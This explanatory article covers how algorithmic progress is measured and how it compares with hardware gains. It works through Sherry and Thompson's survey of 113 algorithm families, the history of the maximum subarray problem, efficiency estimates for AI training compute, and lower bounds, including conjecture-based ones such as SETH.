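# How fast algorithms improve across different problems, and how that compares with hardware

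## What algorithmic progress is and how a rate is calculated

An algorithm is a step-by-step method for solving a problem. Algorithmic progress means finding a method that gets the same result with less computation. Hardware progress means building machines that deliver more computation per chip or per dollar. Both make programs finish sooner, so running time alone can't distinguish them. Algorithmic gains vary enormously between problems. On large inputs, some textbook problems now take less than a millionth of the work that the earliest method required, while for others nobody has improved on the earliest method.

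### Counting steps instead of seconds

Suppose a computer has to find one name in an alphabetical list of a million entries. It can compare the name with each entry in turn, which takes up to a million checks. Or it can look at the middle entry, discard the half of the list where the name cannot be, and repeat with what remains. This takes about 20 checks at most, because doubling 1 twenty times gives slightly more than a million. A machine 100 times faster would finish either search in a hundredth of the time, but it would make just as many checks. Switching to the second method cuts the maximum number of checks from a million to about 20, a factor of about 50,000, on any machine.

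A worked example in *Binary Search*, a page of Dartmouth course notes, puts the better of two search methods at a disadvantage. The one-by-one search needs 2n instructions for n entries and runs at 100 million instructions a second. The halving search has more complicated code, so it needs 25 × log₂ n instructions, and it runs on a machine 100 times slower. On 10 million entries, the one-by-one search takes 0.2 seconds and the halving search takes about 0.0006. With these instruction counts and equal machines, the one-by-one search is faster only on lists of fewer than about 80 entries.

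Running time in seconds is a poor measure of an algorithm. A lecturer on MIT OpenCourseWare points out that it depends on the machine's speed, the quality of the programming language's implementation and the input, so two similar-looking inputs might take 2 minutes and an hour. Computer scientists therefore count basic steps. Time complexity describes how the number of steps grows with the input size n, ignoring constant factors. The one-by-one search is O(n) and the halving search is O(log n). A method that takes 0.5(n² + n) steps is O(n²), because the n² term soon becomes much larger than the n term.

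These counts usually refer to the worst case, the input of a given size that takes the most steps. For the one-by-one search, that is a name at the end of the list or one that is missing. When the name is present, the search takes about half a million checks on average. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, preferred the worst case because it requires no assumption about which inputs will occur and because papers report it most often.

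They also grouped algorithms into families, each containing all the algorithms that solve the same problem. The comparison sorting family, for instance, has 18 members in their data, including merge sort and bubble sort. A family's boundaries determine where a gain applies. Halving works only on a sorted list, so its gain of 50,000 belongs to the family "search a sorted list" and doesn't help someone with an unsorted list. Some families also have a known lower bound, a number of steps that no algorithm for the problem can beat. Halving already reaches the lower bound for searching a sorted list by comparisons, so later researchers can only reduce the constants.

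### One improvement, three different numbers

A better algorithm can do the same job with less computation, get a better result from the same computation, or solve a larger problem in the same time. These are different kinds of improvement, though people tend to treat them as interchangeable.

In the name search, the size of the gain depends on how it is measured. Halving needs 50,000 times less computation than the one-by-one search to guarantee finding a name among a million entries. With a budget of only 1,000 checks, the one-by-one search covers a thousandth of the list, so it finds a randomly placed name one time in 1,000, while halving finds it every time. That is a 1,000-fold gain in the chance of success. The gain in problem size is absurdly large, because the longest list that 1,000 checks can cover grows from 1,000 entries to about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 302 digits.

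A less extreme case is the maximum subarray problem, which asks for the stretch of consecutive numbers with the largest sum. The statistician Ulf Grenander proposed an O(n³) method in 1977 and soon improved it to O(n²). For a list of a million numbers, this cuts the number of operations by a factor of a million. But in the time the old method took on that list, the new one can handle a list only 1,000 times longer, because a billion squared equals a million cubed.

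Sherry and Thompson rejected the problem-size measure because it forces the analyst to assume how much computing power the user has. They measured the saving in operations instead, as has most later work. This saving depends on the problem size, n, so a gain quoted without n tells the reader very little. Moving from O(n) to O(log n) cuts the number of operations by a factor of 2 when n is 4, 4 when n is 16, and about 50,000 when n is a million.

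Progress in AI models has to be measured differently, because a trained model gives approximate answers and nobody has a clear measure of how hard its problem is, so there is no n to put into a formula. Researchers can compare scores, but equal gains in score can represent very different amounts of progress. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) note that going from 94.99% accuracy to 99.99% is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%. Both are gains of 5 points, but the first cuts the error rate about 500-fold and the second cuts it by less than half. They therefore held performance constant and counted the computation needed to reach it.

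Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, count one method as two times better than another if it reaches the same benchmark threshold with half the computation. They found that the choice of threshold alone can change the measured pace of progress by around a factor of ten. An old model can reach an easy threshold with a little extra computation, so the new method seems to save little, but the old model might need an arbitrarily large amount to reach a hard one.

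### From a gain to a yearly rate

The arithmetic is short. With t for the number of years between the old method and the new one, and h for the halving time in months (the time in which the computation needed for a fixed result falls by half):

- gain = old operations / new operations
- yearly rate = gain^(1/t) − 1
- yearly factor = 2^(12/h)

Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold over seven years. The seventh root of 44 is about 1.72, so efficiency grew 72% a year. At that rate, the computation needed halves in a little over 15 months; they report 16. Erdil and Besiroglu used a statistical model to estimate a halving time of 9 months for the same task. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated about 8 months for language models in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024).

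| Estimate | Halving time | Yearly factor | Yearly rate | Computation still needed after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, images | 16 months | 2^(12/16) ≈ 1.7 | 68% | 59% |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, images | 9 months | 2^(12/9) ≈ 2.5 | 152% | 40% |
| Ho and colleagues, language | 8 months | 2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 | 183% | 35% |

Both statistical estimates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 9-month estimate is 4 to 25 months, which corresponds to improvement of 8× to 1.4× a year. For the 8-month estimate, it is roughly 5 to 14 months, or 5.3× to 1.8× a year.

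Papers also report rates in different units. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the 9-month halving as a rate of 0.92 per year. This is a continuous growth rate, the natural logarithm of 2.5, and is equivalent to growth of 152% a year, not 92%. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the same estimate as 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, roughly 60× a year and a halving time of 2 months. When a rate is given as a percentage, the computation needed falls by a smaller percentage. For example, a yearly rate of 68% means that the computation needed falls by 41%, not 68%.

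A yearly rate is also an average, so it can hide very uneven progress. If an algorithm family improved a millionfold in one year and not at all in the other 39, its average over the 40 years would be 41% a year. Sherry and Thompson found that algorithms tend to improve in large, infrequent steps, whereas hardware improved smoothly.

### Effective compute and the shifted curve

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

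The research group Epoch AI explains progress in training methods with a graph of capability against training compute, where each step along the compute axis is a tenfold increase. Models trained with the same method lie on a rising line, and a better method shifts that line to the left. After the shift, a given capability takes less compute by some factor, and a given amount of compute produces a more capable model. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes the same two changes with money on the horizontal axis. It calls the lower cost of a given performance the access effect, because more people can afford it, and the higher performance for a given budget the performance effect.

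The slope of the line converts one reading into the other. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 38 benchmarks into a single capability score C and related it to training compute F:

C = k log F + b

Here k is the slope and b is the quality of the methods. The estimates are that b rises by 0.297 a year and that k is 0.168, so the compute needed for a fixed score falls by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. This is the same improvement as a gain of about 0.3 capability points a year with compute held fixed. The step from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 was about 0.55 points. The factor of 6 is uncertain because different model series gave different slopes, and the results ranged from 1× to 50×.

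Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a chosen reference date. Hernandez and Brown calculated that it grew 7.5 million-fold from 2012 to 2018, as the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and methods became 25 times more efficient. A developer still using 2012 methods would have had to increase training compute by that much to match the models of 2018. Hernandez and Brown call this part of their work more speculative than the rest. It applies a rate measured on image classification to game-playing and language systems.

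For a single invention the usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) sets out the calculation for techniques applied after training:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the performance with the technique, at the same C.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to reach that higher performance.

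The gain is C′/C, which measures how much extra compute the older method, called the reference algorithm, needs to match the new one. The AlexNet figure instead measures how much compute the new method saves in matching the old one. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* warns that discussions often conflate the two. The two measures agree as long as the old and new lines are parallel, but they can differ when a gain depends on scale. In an invented example from Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, a technique is worth 1.1× at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4× at 10²⁵.

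The line often shifts because of something other than an algorithm in the ordinary sense, such as better training data, so Epoch AI speaks of software progress, which covers both data and algorithms. Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, fits this picture badly. It reaches the larger model's level with less compute but does not carry a developer past that level, so multiplying the biggest compute budget by the gain from distillation would overstate what that budget can achieve.

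Dollar costs reflect progress in both hardware and algorithms. Pilz and colleagues separate the two by treating hardware as what determines how many operations a dollar buys, and algorithms as what determines how much performance those operations yield. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, at least a 200-fold fall. If the operations a dollar buys double every two years, their figure for AI chips, hardware explains a factor of 4. The remaining factor of at least 50 includes better methods, cheaper cloud rental and fuller use of each chip. A different measure of hardware progress would split the total differently.

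### Why forecasters want the number, and how researchers obtain it

Forecasters of AI need the rate of algorithmic progress because they combine it with growth in spending and improvements in hardware. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies a 1.5× yearly improvement in hardware per dollar by 2.5× growth in spending and a 3× improvement in algorithms to get 11.25× a year, which it rounds down to 10×. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, which forecasts when AI might transform the economy, uses spending and hardware prices to calculate the "physical FLOP" available in each year, then uses algorithmic progress to convert these into "effective FLOP".

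The rate of algorithmic progress also matters to governments if their rules apply to models above some amount of training compute. As methods improve, a model of the same capability needs less compute and can fall below the threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. That range is too wide to help regulators much, because over three years a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to drop to about 4 × 10²⁴ at the slow end and below 5 × 10²⁰ at the fast end to keep covering equally capable models.

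Researchers measure algorithmic progress in several ways, both in AI and in computing generally. Some calculate how many operations algorithms need, comparing the time complexity of the oldest and newest in a family. Others run old and new programs on the same computer. In 2010, US presidential science advisers claimed that algorithms had improved faster than processors in many areas, based on data about linear solvers, which are programs for a standard kind of optimisation problem. For chess engines or the factoring of large numbers, analysts look at past ratings and records and try to subtract the contribution of faster machines.

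A common way to estimate algorithmic progress in AI is to fit a statistical model to published results. This approach starts from a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates an AI model's error to its size, training data and training compute. It then attributes to better methods any improvement that the extra compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity, as the growth that measured inputs do not explain. In both cases, any error in measuring the inputs also affects the estimate.

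Experiments avoid that problem by training models from scratch. In an ablation, the experimenter removes or reverts one component and measures how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) did this for language models and wrote the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, f(C), so that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old one with C. Such experiments are limited in scale because few researchers can afford to retrain large models to measure each component's contribution.

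## A survey of 113 problems by their worst-case running time

US presidential advisers based their 2010 claim on linear solvers alone. Sherry and Thompson wanted to know whether linear solvers were typical, so they compiled the history of 113 algorithm families and calculated how much computation each had saved since its first algorithm. They derived all their results from the dates and step counts of published algorithms, without running any programs. This let them cover far more problems than earlier studies, which had followed one or a few at a time, but it also makes their results depend on several conventions, especially the input size they assume.

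### How they chose the problems

The survey covers 11 subfields of computer science, including combinatorics, cryptography, robotics and bioinformatics. These were the subfields that overlapped most in the coursework of 20 leading universities. For each subfield, the survey took one widely used textbook per decade since the 1960s. Some subfields had no textbooks in the early decades, so the total was 57 books. A problem qualified if a textbook author considered it important enough to discuss and at least one research paper addressed it. Requiring a research paper excluded teaching exercises such as the Tower of Hanoi. The search for other algorithms that solve the same problems covered journals, theses, course material and Wikipedia. In all, the survey used more than 1,137 research papers.

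The survey covers only exact algorithms, which guarantee the correct answer to a precisely stated problem. This rules out approximate algorithms and tasks with no precise answer, such as finding the edges of objects in a photograph. Sherry and Thompson left out quantum algorithms because the machines to run them did not yet exist. An algorithm counts as an improvement only if it lowers the worst-case time complexity of its family. An algorithm that needs less memory for the same number of steps doesn't count, nor does a parallel algorithm that spreads the same total work over many processors. The average family has eight algorithms, but only 1.44 improvements after the first.

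### One family from start to finish

The maximum subarray problem has an unusually well-documented history. Jon Bentley, who saw much of it happen, tells it in *Algorithm Design Techniques*, a textbook chapter from the 1980s. His example is the list 31, −41, 59, 26, −53, 58, 97, −93, −23, 84. The stretch with the largest sum runs from 59 to 97 and adds up to 187. It includes the −53 because the numbers on either side more than make up for it.

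The brute-force method tries every possible start and end and adds up the numbers in between. There are n starting points, up to n end points for each, and up to n additions for each pair, so the method takes O(n³) time.

Ulf Grenander's improvement avoids adding the same numbers again. The stretch from 59 to 26 sums to 85, so the program needs only one addition to include the −53 and get the sum of the next stretch. It still checks every stretch, but each takes one step instead of up to n, so the running time is O(n²).

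The computer scientist Michael Shamos found a third method, which cuts the list in half. The best stretch lies in the left half, lies in the right half or crosses the middle. The first two cases are smaller versions of the same problem, so the program halves those lists repeatedly. For a stretch that crosses the middle, it scans outward from the middle in both directions and keeps the largest sum on each side. Each round of halving takes about n steps and there are log₂ n rounds, so the method is O(n log n).

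Jay Kadane, a statistician, needed only one pass through the list. His method keeps a running sum and resets it to zero whenever it becomes negative, because removing a beginning that sums to less than zero always increases a stretch's total. On Bentley's list the running sum goes 31, 0, 59, 85, 32, 90, 187, 94, 71, 155, and the answer is the largest of these, 187. This takes O(n) steps. Any correct method has to read all n numbers, so no later algorithm can have a lower time complexity on an ordinary computer.

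| Method | Year | Time complexity | Steps at n = 1 million | Gain over brute force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 1977 | O(n³) | 10¹⁸ | 1 |
| Grenander | 1977 | O(n²) | 10¹² | 1 million |
| Shamos | 1978 | O(n log n) | 2 × 10⁷ | 50 billion |
| Kadane | 1982 | O(n) | 10⁶ | 1 trillion |

The years come from Algorithm Wiki's *1D Maximum Subarray (Maximum Subarray Problem)*, an entry in the public database that grew out of the survey. It lists nine algorithms, three of which count as improvements on brute force. Most of the others are no faster than an algorithm already known. Two parallel algorithms, from 1995 and 2014, finish in O(log n) time, but only by using many processors.

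For a gain of a trillion, the yearly rate depends enormously on the number of years counted:

| Span | Years | Yearly factor | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 to 1979 | 2 | 10^(12/2) = 1 million | about 100 million % |
| 1977 to 1982 | 5 | 10^(12/5) ≈ 251 | about 25,000% |
| 1977 to 2019 | 42 | 10^(12/42) ≈ 1.93 | about 93% |

The two-year span reflects doubt about the date of the last step. Kadane (2023), in *Two Kadane Algorithms for the Maximum Sum Subarray Problem*, recalls proposing the linear method at a seminar in the late 1970s, not in 1982. Progress was even faster in Bentley's account, in which Shamos designed his algorithm overnight and Kadane designed his in less than a minute, at a seminar a few days after Shamos had shown Bentley the problem.

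Sherry and Thompson start the span no earlier than 1940, so that algorithms from ancient Greece don't end up with rates near zero, but their formula doesn't specify when the span ends. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026), a later study from Thompson's group, uses a modified version of the formula and counts the years since the first algorithm. The long span also fits the published results better. Sherry and Thompson attribute the rates above 1,000% a year to problems that moved from exponential to faster running times, but on the five-year span, maximum subarray would have such a rate without ever having been exponential. So 93% is probably closest to the figure their method gives for this family.

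### What they found

Sherry and Thompson measured hardware progress from 1978 to 2017 using SPECint, a benchmark of processor performance. The choice of benchmark affects the result. Their earlier draft, *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, puts the hardware improvement since 1978 at 50,000-fold, or about 32% a year over 39 years.

They could calculate rates for 110 of the 113 families. In the other three, the formulas for the old and new algorithms were too different to compare.

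| Input size n | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

The median falls between two large groups of families and is not typical of either. Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, even at the largest problem size, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year.

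The families in the fast group mostly began with an exponential algorithm, one whose number of steps multiplies each time the input grows by one item. Gordon (2021), in *How quickly do algorithms improve?*, MIT's announcement of the survey, compares this to guessing the combination of a lock. A lock with four ten-digit dials has 10,000 combinations, few enough for a person to try, but a lock with fifty dials has 10⁵⁰. In the survey, 31% of families started with exponential running times or worse. For some of them, researchers later found a polynomial algorithm, one whose number of steps grows only as a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. One example is finding the order of multiplying a chain of matrices that takes the fewest operations.

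A gain of this kind remains enormous even when averaged over decades. Going from 2ⁿ steps to n³ over 50 years is an average improvement of nearly 700,000-fold a year when n is only 1,000, far more than any improvement in hardware. But the figure doesn't measure computation that anyone saved, because no one could have carried out 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. The new algorithm made the problem solvable at that size.

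### Why the size of the input changes the answer

Faster hardware speeds up every step by the same factor regardless of input size, while the gain from a better time complexity grows with the input. Sherry and Thompson give the example of nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored item most similar to a given one. A better time complexity made this search 15 times faster for 100 items and about 4 million times faster for 100 million.

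The size at which algorithms overtake hardware is easy to work out for polynomial algorithms. If the old method takes nᵃ steps, the new one takes nᵇ, and t years separate them, then:

- gain = n^(a − b)
- yearly factor = n^((a − b)/t)
- the algorithm beats 32% hardware growth when n > 1.32^(t/(a − b))

Suppose an algorithm family's running time fell from n² to n over 40 years. It would have improved by 19% a year at n = 1,000, 41% at a million and 68% at a billion, overtaking hardware at about 66,000 items. If its running time had fallen only to n^1.5, it would need more than 4 billion items to overtake hardware. Going from n log n to n would have made it 30 times faster at n = 1 billion, an improvement of 9% a year, and it would not catch up with hardware at any realistic size.

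Whether algorithms have improved faster than hardware depends on the input size, n. In the survey, the median family outpaces hardware only when inputs reach about 1.06 trillion items. Storing that many numbers at 8 bytes each takes more than 8 terabytes. A physicist or a web company may well have inputs of that size, but most people who sort a table or plan a route do not.

The paper's abstract states that 30% to 43% of families matched or beat hardware "for moderate-sized problems". Those are the figures for a million and a billion items. The 18% figure for a thousand items appears only in the body, and Gordon gives only the 43%, for "large computing problems". For problems with a thousand items, faster processors did more than better algorithms in 82% of the families.

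The meaning of n also differs between problems. For matrices, it is the number of entries, so n = 1 million means a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix. For networks, it is the number of points plus the number of connections. Sherry and Thompson generally took a typical ratio of the two from at least three published studies.

### How often a family improves

Sherry and Thompson also estimated how likely a family is to move to a better complexity class. For each year from 1940 to 2019, they divided the number of families that made a given move by the number that could have made it, and averaged the results over the years. Each year, a cubic family had a 1.55% chance of becoming quadratic, and a quadratic family had a 0.5% chance of becoming linear. If these chances stayed constant, 46% of cubic families would become quadratic within 40 years, and 18% of quadratic families would become linear.

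These classes are coarse. An algorithm that takes n^2.7 steps counts as cubic, so a reduction from n^2.9 to n^2.8 raises the family's yearly rate of improvement but doesn't count as a move between classes.

The chances also changed over time. In the 1970s, researchers opened up 23 new families and improved 34% of those already known. Both numbers were lower in later decades, so an average over 1940 to 2019 overstates the pace of the last few decades. Sherry and Thompson were unsure why progress slowed. Some algorithms may already have been as good as they could be, a possibility that Liu (2021) set out to test in *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*. The easy improvements may have run out, or researchers may have turned to approximate algorithms, although that shift could just as well have been a result of the slowdown.

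### Whether the dropped constants matter

Dropping constant factors is harmless if the old and new algorithms have similar constants. If better algorithms usually do more work per item, the survey overstates progress.

Maximum subarray gives an idea of how large the error is. Bentley timed all four methods on the same computer. Brute force took 3.4n³ microseconds and Kadane's method took 33n, so the constant for Kadane's method was about ten times larger. For a million numbers, he extrapolated to 108,000 years for brute force and 33 seconds for Kadane's method. That is a speedup by a factor of about 100 billion, rather than the factor of a trillion found by ignoring the constants. Over 42 years, this lowers the yearly rate of improvement from 93% to 83%.

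Bentley then tried to make the constants as unequal as he could by running a carefully tuned version of the cubic method on a Cray-1 supercomputer and the linear method on a TRS-80, a cheap home computer, in the slow language BASIC. The constants differed by a factor of 6.5 million. The Cray was faster for lists of up to about 2,500 numbers, at which point both machines took about 50 seconds. At 10,000 numbers, the Cray took 49 minutes and the TRS-80 took 3.2 minutes.

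But maximum subarray improved a trillionfold, and most families improved less. For a family that improved by 15% a year over 50 years, a tenfold larger constant would reduce the rate to about 10%, so whether constants tend to grow matters a good deal for such families.

Sherry and Thompson checked whether constant factors affected the measured gains. Only 11% of the papers in their database reported a full count of steps, so they reconstructed the counts from pseudocode, the informal outline of a program that papers often print. For example, the pseudocode for counting sort, an O(n) method, contains four loops through the data, so they counted 4n steps. They could do this for the first and last algorithms of 65% of the families. At n = 1 million, the gains were nearly identical with and without constants. In the families that went from exponential to polynomial time, the constants fell by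 28% on average.

The best-known exception is fast matrix multiplication. The Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm of 1990 and its successors need fewer steps in theory than any practical method, but their constants are so large that Sherry and Thompson knew of no program that uses them. They acknowledge that the families they could not check may include more such cases, since complicated algorithms are more likely to have large constants and their steps are harder to count. The check is convincing for the families it covers, but a third of the families remain unchecked. It also compares only the number of steps, so it doesn't account for newer algorithms whose steps take longer, for instance because they jump around in memory.

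### Where the worst case misleads

A worst-case guarantee can be a poor guide to how an algorithm performs in ordinary use. Kadane recalls that he proposed his algorithm at a seminar on this subject, whose organisers thought worst-case analysis was too pessimistic. Their example was linear programming, where the usual method had a very bad worst case but people had used it successfully on very large problems.

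Using worst-case running time can distort the survey in both directions. If researchers replace an exponential method that nearly always works well with a polynomial one, the survey records a vast gain that users may hardly notice. If they find a method that is a thousand times faster on everyday inputs but no better on the worst one, the survey records no gain. Sherry and Thompson had good reason to use the worst case, since papers report it most often.

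A second rule hides the same sort of progress. When a family goes from one exponential algorithm to another, Sherry and Thompson set its improvement to zero. They argue that going from 2²ⁿ steps to 2ⁿ at n = 1 billion reduces the number of steps by a factor of 2 to the power of a billion, but both algorithms are still impractical at that size.

This is sensible at the sizes in the survey, where any other choice would produce absurd averages. But on small inputs, the same improvement can be decisive. With 40 items and a billion steps a second, 2²ⁿ steps take about 38 million years and 2ⁿ steps take 18 minutes. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of stops, shows how much progress is possible within the exponential class. Sherry and Thompson use it as an example of a problem that is often infeasible at n = 100, but Li and colleagues cite an exact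 solution for 85,900 stops. That solution took 136 years of processor time and an analysis tailored to that one case, and every known exact algorithm for the problem still has an exponential worst case. Some of the families that "hardly improved" have therefore improved for the people who use them.

### Starting points, selection and smooth averages

Every gain in the survey is relative to the first algorithm in the family, which is often the most naive one. Grenander saw that his cubic method for maximum subarray was far too slow and replaced it himself, and Bentley remarks that most programmers see an obvious way to speed it up. If the history began with the quadratic method, the gain at n = 1 million would be a factor of a million instead of a trillion, and the rate since 1977 would be 39% a year instead of 93%. That is still faster than hardware, but not by much. Sherry and Thompson mention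 that first algorithms are often brute force and that the early exponential ones would have been impossibly slow, but they don't recalculate their results from a more realistic starting point. Measuring from the first algorithm is probably the survey's most serious weakness as a measure of what users gained, and it inflates the figures most for the fastest families.

The choice of textbooks could also bias the sample, though it isn't obvious in which direction. Textbook authors like problems where a clever idea beats an obvious method, because these teach students something, but they also include old basics that nobody can improve further. Every family counts equally in the results, so sorting, which computers do constantly, has no more weight than a problem few people ever need to solve.

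The exact list of families has little effect on the results. In their draft, Sherry and Thompson divided the same books and papers into 128 families and measured matrices by their number of rows rather than entries. The share of families that beat hardware was 17%, 30% and 45% at the three sizes, almost the same as in the final version, and the medians were identical. The median family overtook hardware at 1.23 trillion items. Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?*, resolved some ambiguities in the classification and arrived at 118 families. All of these versions draw on the same textbooks, so we can't tell from them whether other books would have led to different results.

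Algorithm families averaged only 1.44 improvements each, so a yearly rate does not describe steady progress. Sherry and Thompson's rates are a fair way to compare two totals over a long period, but they are a poor way to predict progress in any single family. In 1990, someone applying their formula to maximum subarray would have calculated an improvement of about 740% a year since 1977, even though Kadane's method had already reached the limit for that problem.

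## Why progress is uneven: proven limits, memory, parallel machines and approximate answers

A family's total progress cannot exceed the gap between its first algorithm and its lower bound. For maximum subarray, that gap was a factor of n², and researchers had closed it by 1982. Finding the smallest number in an unsorted list of n numbers has taken n steps from the start and can never take fewer, because a program has to look at every number. Differences in this gap explain much of why nearly half of the families in Sherry and Thompson's survey hardly improved.

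A user whose problem has reached its limit can still save memory, spread the work over many processors or settle for an approximate answer. In later surveys, Thompson's group measured how often each helps.

### Proving that no faster algorithm exists

The standard example of a lower bound comes from sorting by comparison. A list of n different items can arrive in n! orders, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The program must distinguish all these orders because each needs a different rearrangement. A comparison has two possible outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ orders. The program therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case. At least half the factors in n! are n/2 or larger, so log₂(n!) is at least (n/2) log₂(n/2), which grows in proportion to n log n.

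For a million items, the lower bound of log₂(n!) is about 18.5 million comparisons. Merge sort, which sorts short pieces of the list and repeatedly merges them, never needs more than 19 million, so a better method could save at most about 2.5%. But the proof covers only programs that sort by comparing items. Counting sort instead tallies how often each value occurs, and it sorts small whole numbers in O(n) steps. Liu, who collected lower bounds for the survey's 113 families, lists integer sorting as a separate family for this reason.

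Algorithms for matrix chain multiplication took longer to reach their limit. The problem is to find the order of multiplying a series of matrices (rectangular tables of numbers) that requires the fewest multiplications of individual numbers. In Liu's example, A has 6 rows and 5 columns, B is 5 by 8, and C is 8 by 4. Multiplying A by B first takes 432 multiplications, while starting with B and C takes 280 and gives the same result. Checking every order takes exponential time. In 1973, Godbole reduced this to O(n³) by solving short stretches of the chain first and reusing the answers. Hu and Shing reached O(n log n) in 1981, and about ten years later Ramanan proved that n log n is also the lower bound, which established that no algorithm could improve on that growth rate.

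### Limits that depend on a conjecture

The evidence is weaker for sequence alignment, also known as edit distance. The task is to find the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one string into another. For example, turning PREDICTION into PREDILECTION takes two insertions. Biologists use the same calculation to compare DNA. An O(n²) method dates from 1968, and in 2015 two teams showed that no algorithm can be faster by a fixed power of n if a conjecture called the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is true.

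Satisfiability is the problem of setting N true-or-false variables so that they meet every condition in a list. Trying all the settings takes 2ᴺ steps. In k-SAT, each condition mentions at most k variables. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is the conjecture that for any ε above zero there is some k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1 − ε)N) steps.

The link to strings works as follows:

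1. Split the variables into two halves, each with about 2^(N/2) possible settings.
2. For every setting of a half, list the conditions that it fails to meet by itself.
3. The original problem has a solution if some setting of the first half and some setting of the second have no failed condition in common.
4. Encode the two collections as two strings, of length about 2^(N/2), whose edit distance reveals whether such a pair exists.

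A quadratic algorithm on these strings takes about 2ᴺ steps, no better than trying every possibility. Zhou (2026) calculates in *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* that an O(n^1.9) algorithm would reduce this to about 2^(0.95N), which would contradict the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH).

Liu counted sequence alignment as optimal because most computer scientists believed SETH. In October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that refutes SETH. For every fixed k, the algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^O(N log log N / √(log N)) steps, so the exponent grows more slowly than N. Lance Fortnow explains the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, and points out that the consequences of a false conjecture may still be true. The refutation has not produced a faster alignment algorithm, but it has removed the main reason for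 thinking that none exists.

Researchers have started to rebuild the argument on other assumptions. Zhou derives the same quadratic limit from a newer hypothesis about satisfiability problems whose conditions grow longer as N grows, a case that OpenAI's guarantee for fixed k does not cover. *Edit Distance Approximation* (2026) starts from step 3 and assumes directly that no algorithm can find a matching pair much faster than checking every pair. Both assumptions are reasonable, but as with SETH, the main evidence for them is that attempts to refute them have failed.

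Gasarch had written about this weakness two years earlier, in notes he published in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). He thinks there is good reason to doubt that a fast algorithm for satisfiability exists, because it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the large class NP. He could find no comparable argument for three popular conjectures about the exact running times of particular problems, only that many people had tried and failed to refute them. By the time he published the notes, AI companies had refuted all three. A limit that depends on such a conjecture should count for much less than the limit for sorting.

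### How many families have reached their limit

Liu found that 64% of the 113 families were optimal, meaning that the best algorithm matched the lower bound up to constant factors. Another 15% had a gap smaller than a factor of n. In later papers from the group, Rome and colleagues cite the 64% figure, while Li and colleagues write that around half of the families are optimal. Neither paper explains the difference. A later working paper may have revised the data, but the most likely explanation is the way Liu counted the hardest problems.

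| Families that appear to make up the 64% | Number |
|---|---|
| Optimal at O(n) | 32 |
| Optimal at O(n log n) | 12 |
| Optimal at O(n²) | 6 |
| Exponential, with a bound that Liu treats as matching | 22 |
| Total | 72 of 113 |

Most of the 22 exponential families are NP-hard, which means a polynomial algorithm for any of those would provide one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists think this is impossible, a belief known as P ≠ NP. If none of the 22 families is counted as optimal, 50 of the 113 are, or 44%. If the 22 are also left out of the total, the share is 50 of 91, or 55%, so "around half" fits either calculation.

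The lower figure is the better guide to how much progress remains possible. Even if P ≠ NP, NP-hardness rules out only polynomial algorithms, so someone may still find a faster exponential one. For example, OpenAI's new satisfiability algorithm speeds up three-colouring, a family that Liu counted as finished. This problem, one of the 22 families, is to decide whether three colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match. It can be written as a 3-SAT problem with three true-or-false variables per point, one for each colour, so the new algorithm solves it in a running time whose exponent grows more slowly than the number of points.

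This improvement has no practical value yet. With a billion variables, log log N / √(log N) is about 0.9, so even if the hidden constant were 1, the exponent would be only about a tenth smaller than N. The algorithm also doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem because, as Fortnow explains, translating that problem into 3-SAT requires too many extra variables.

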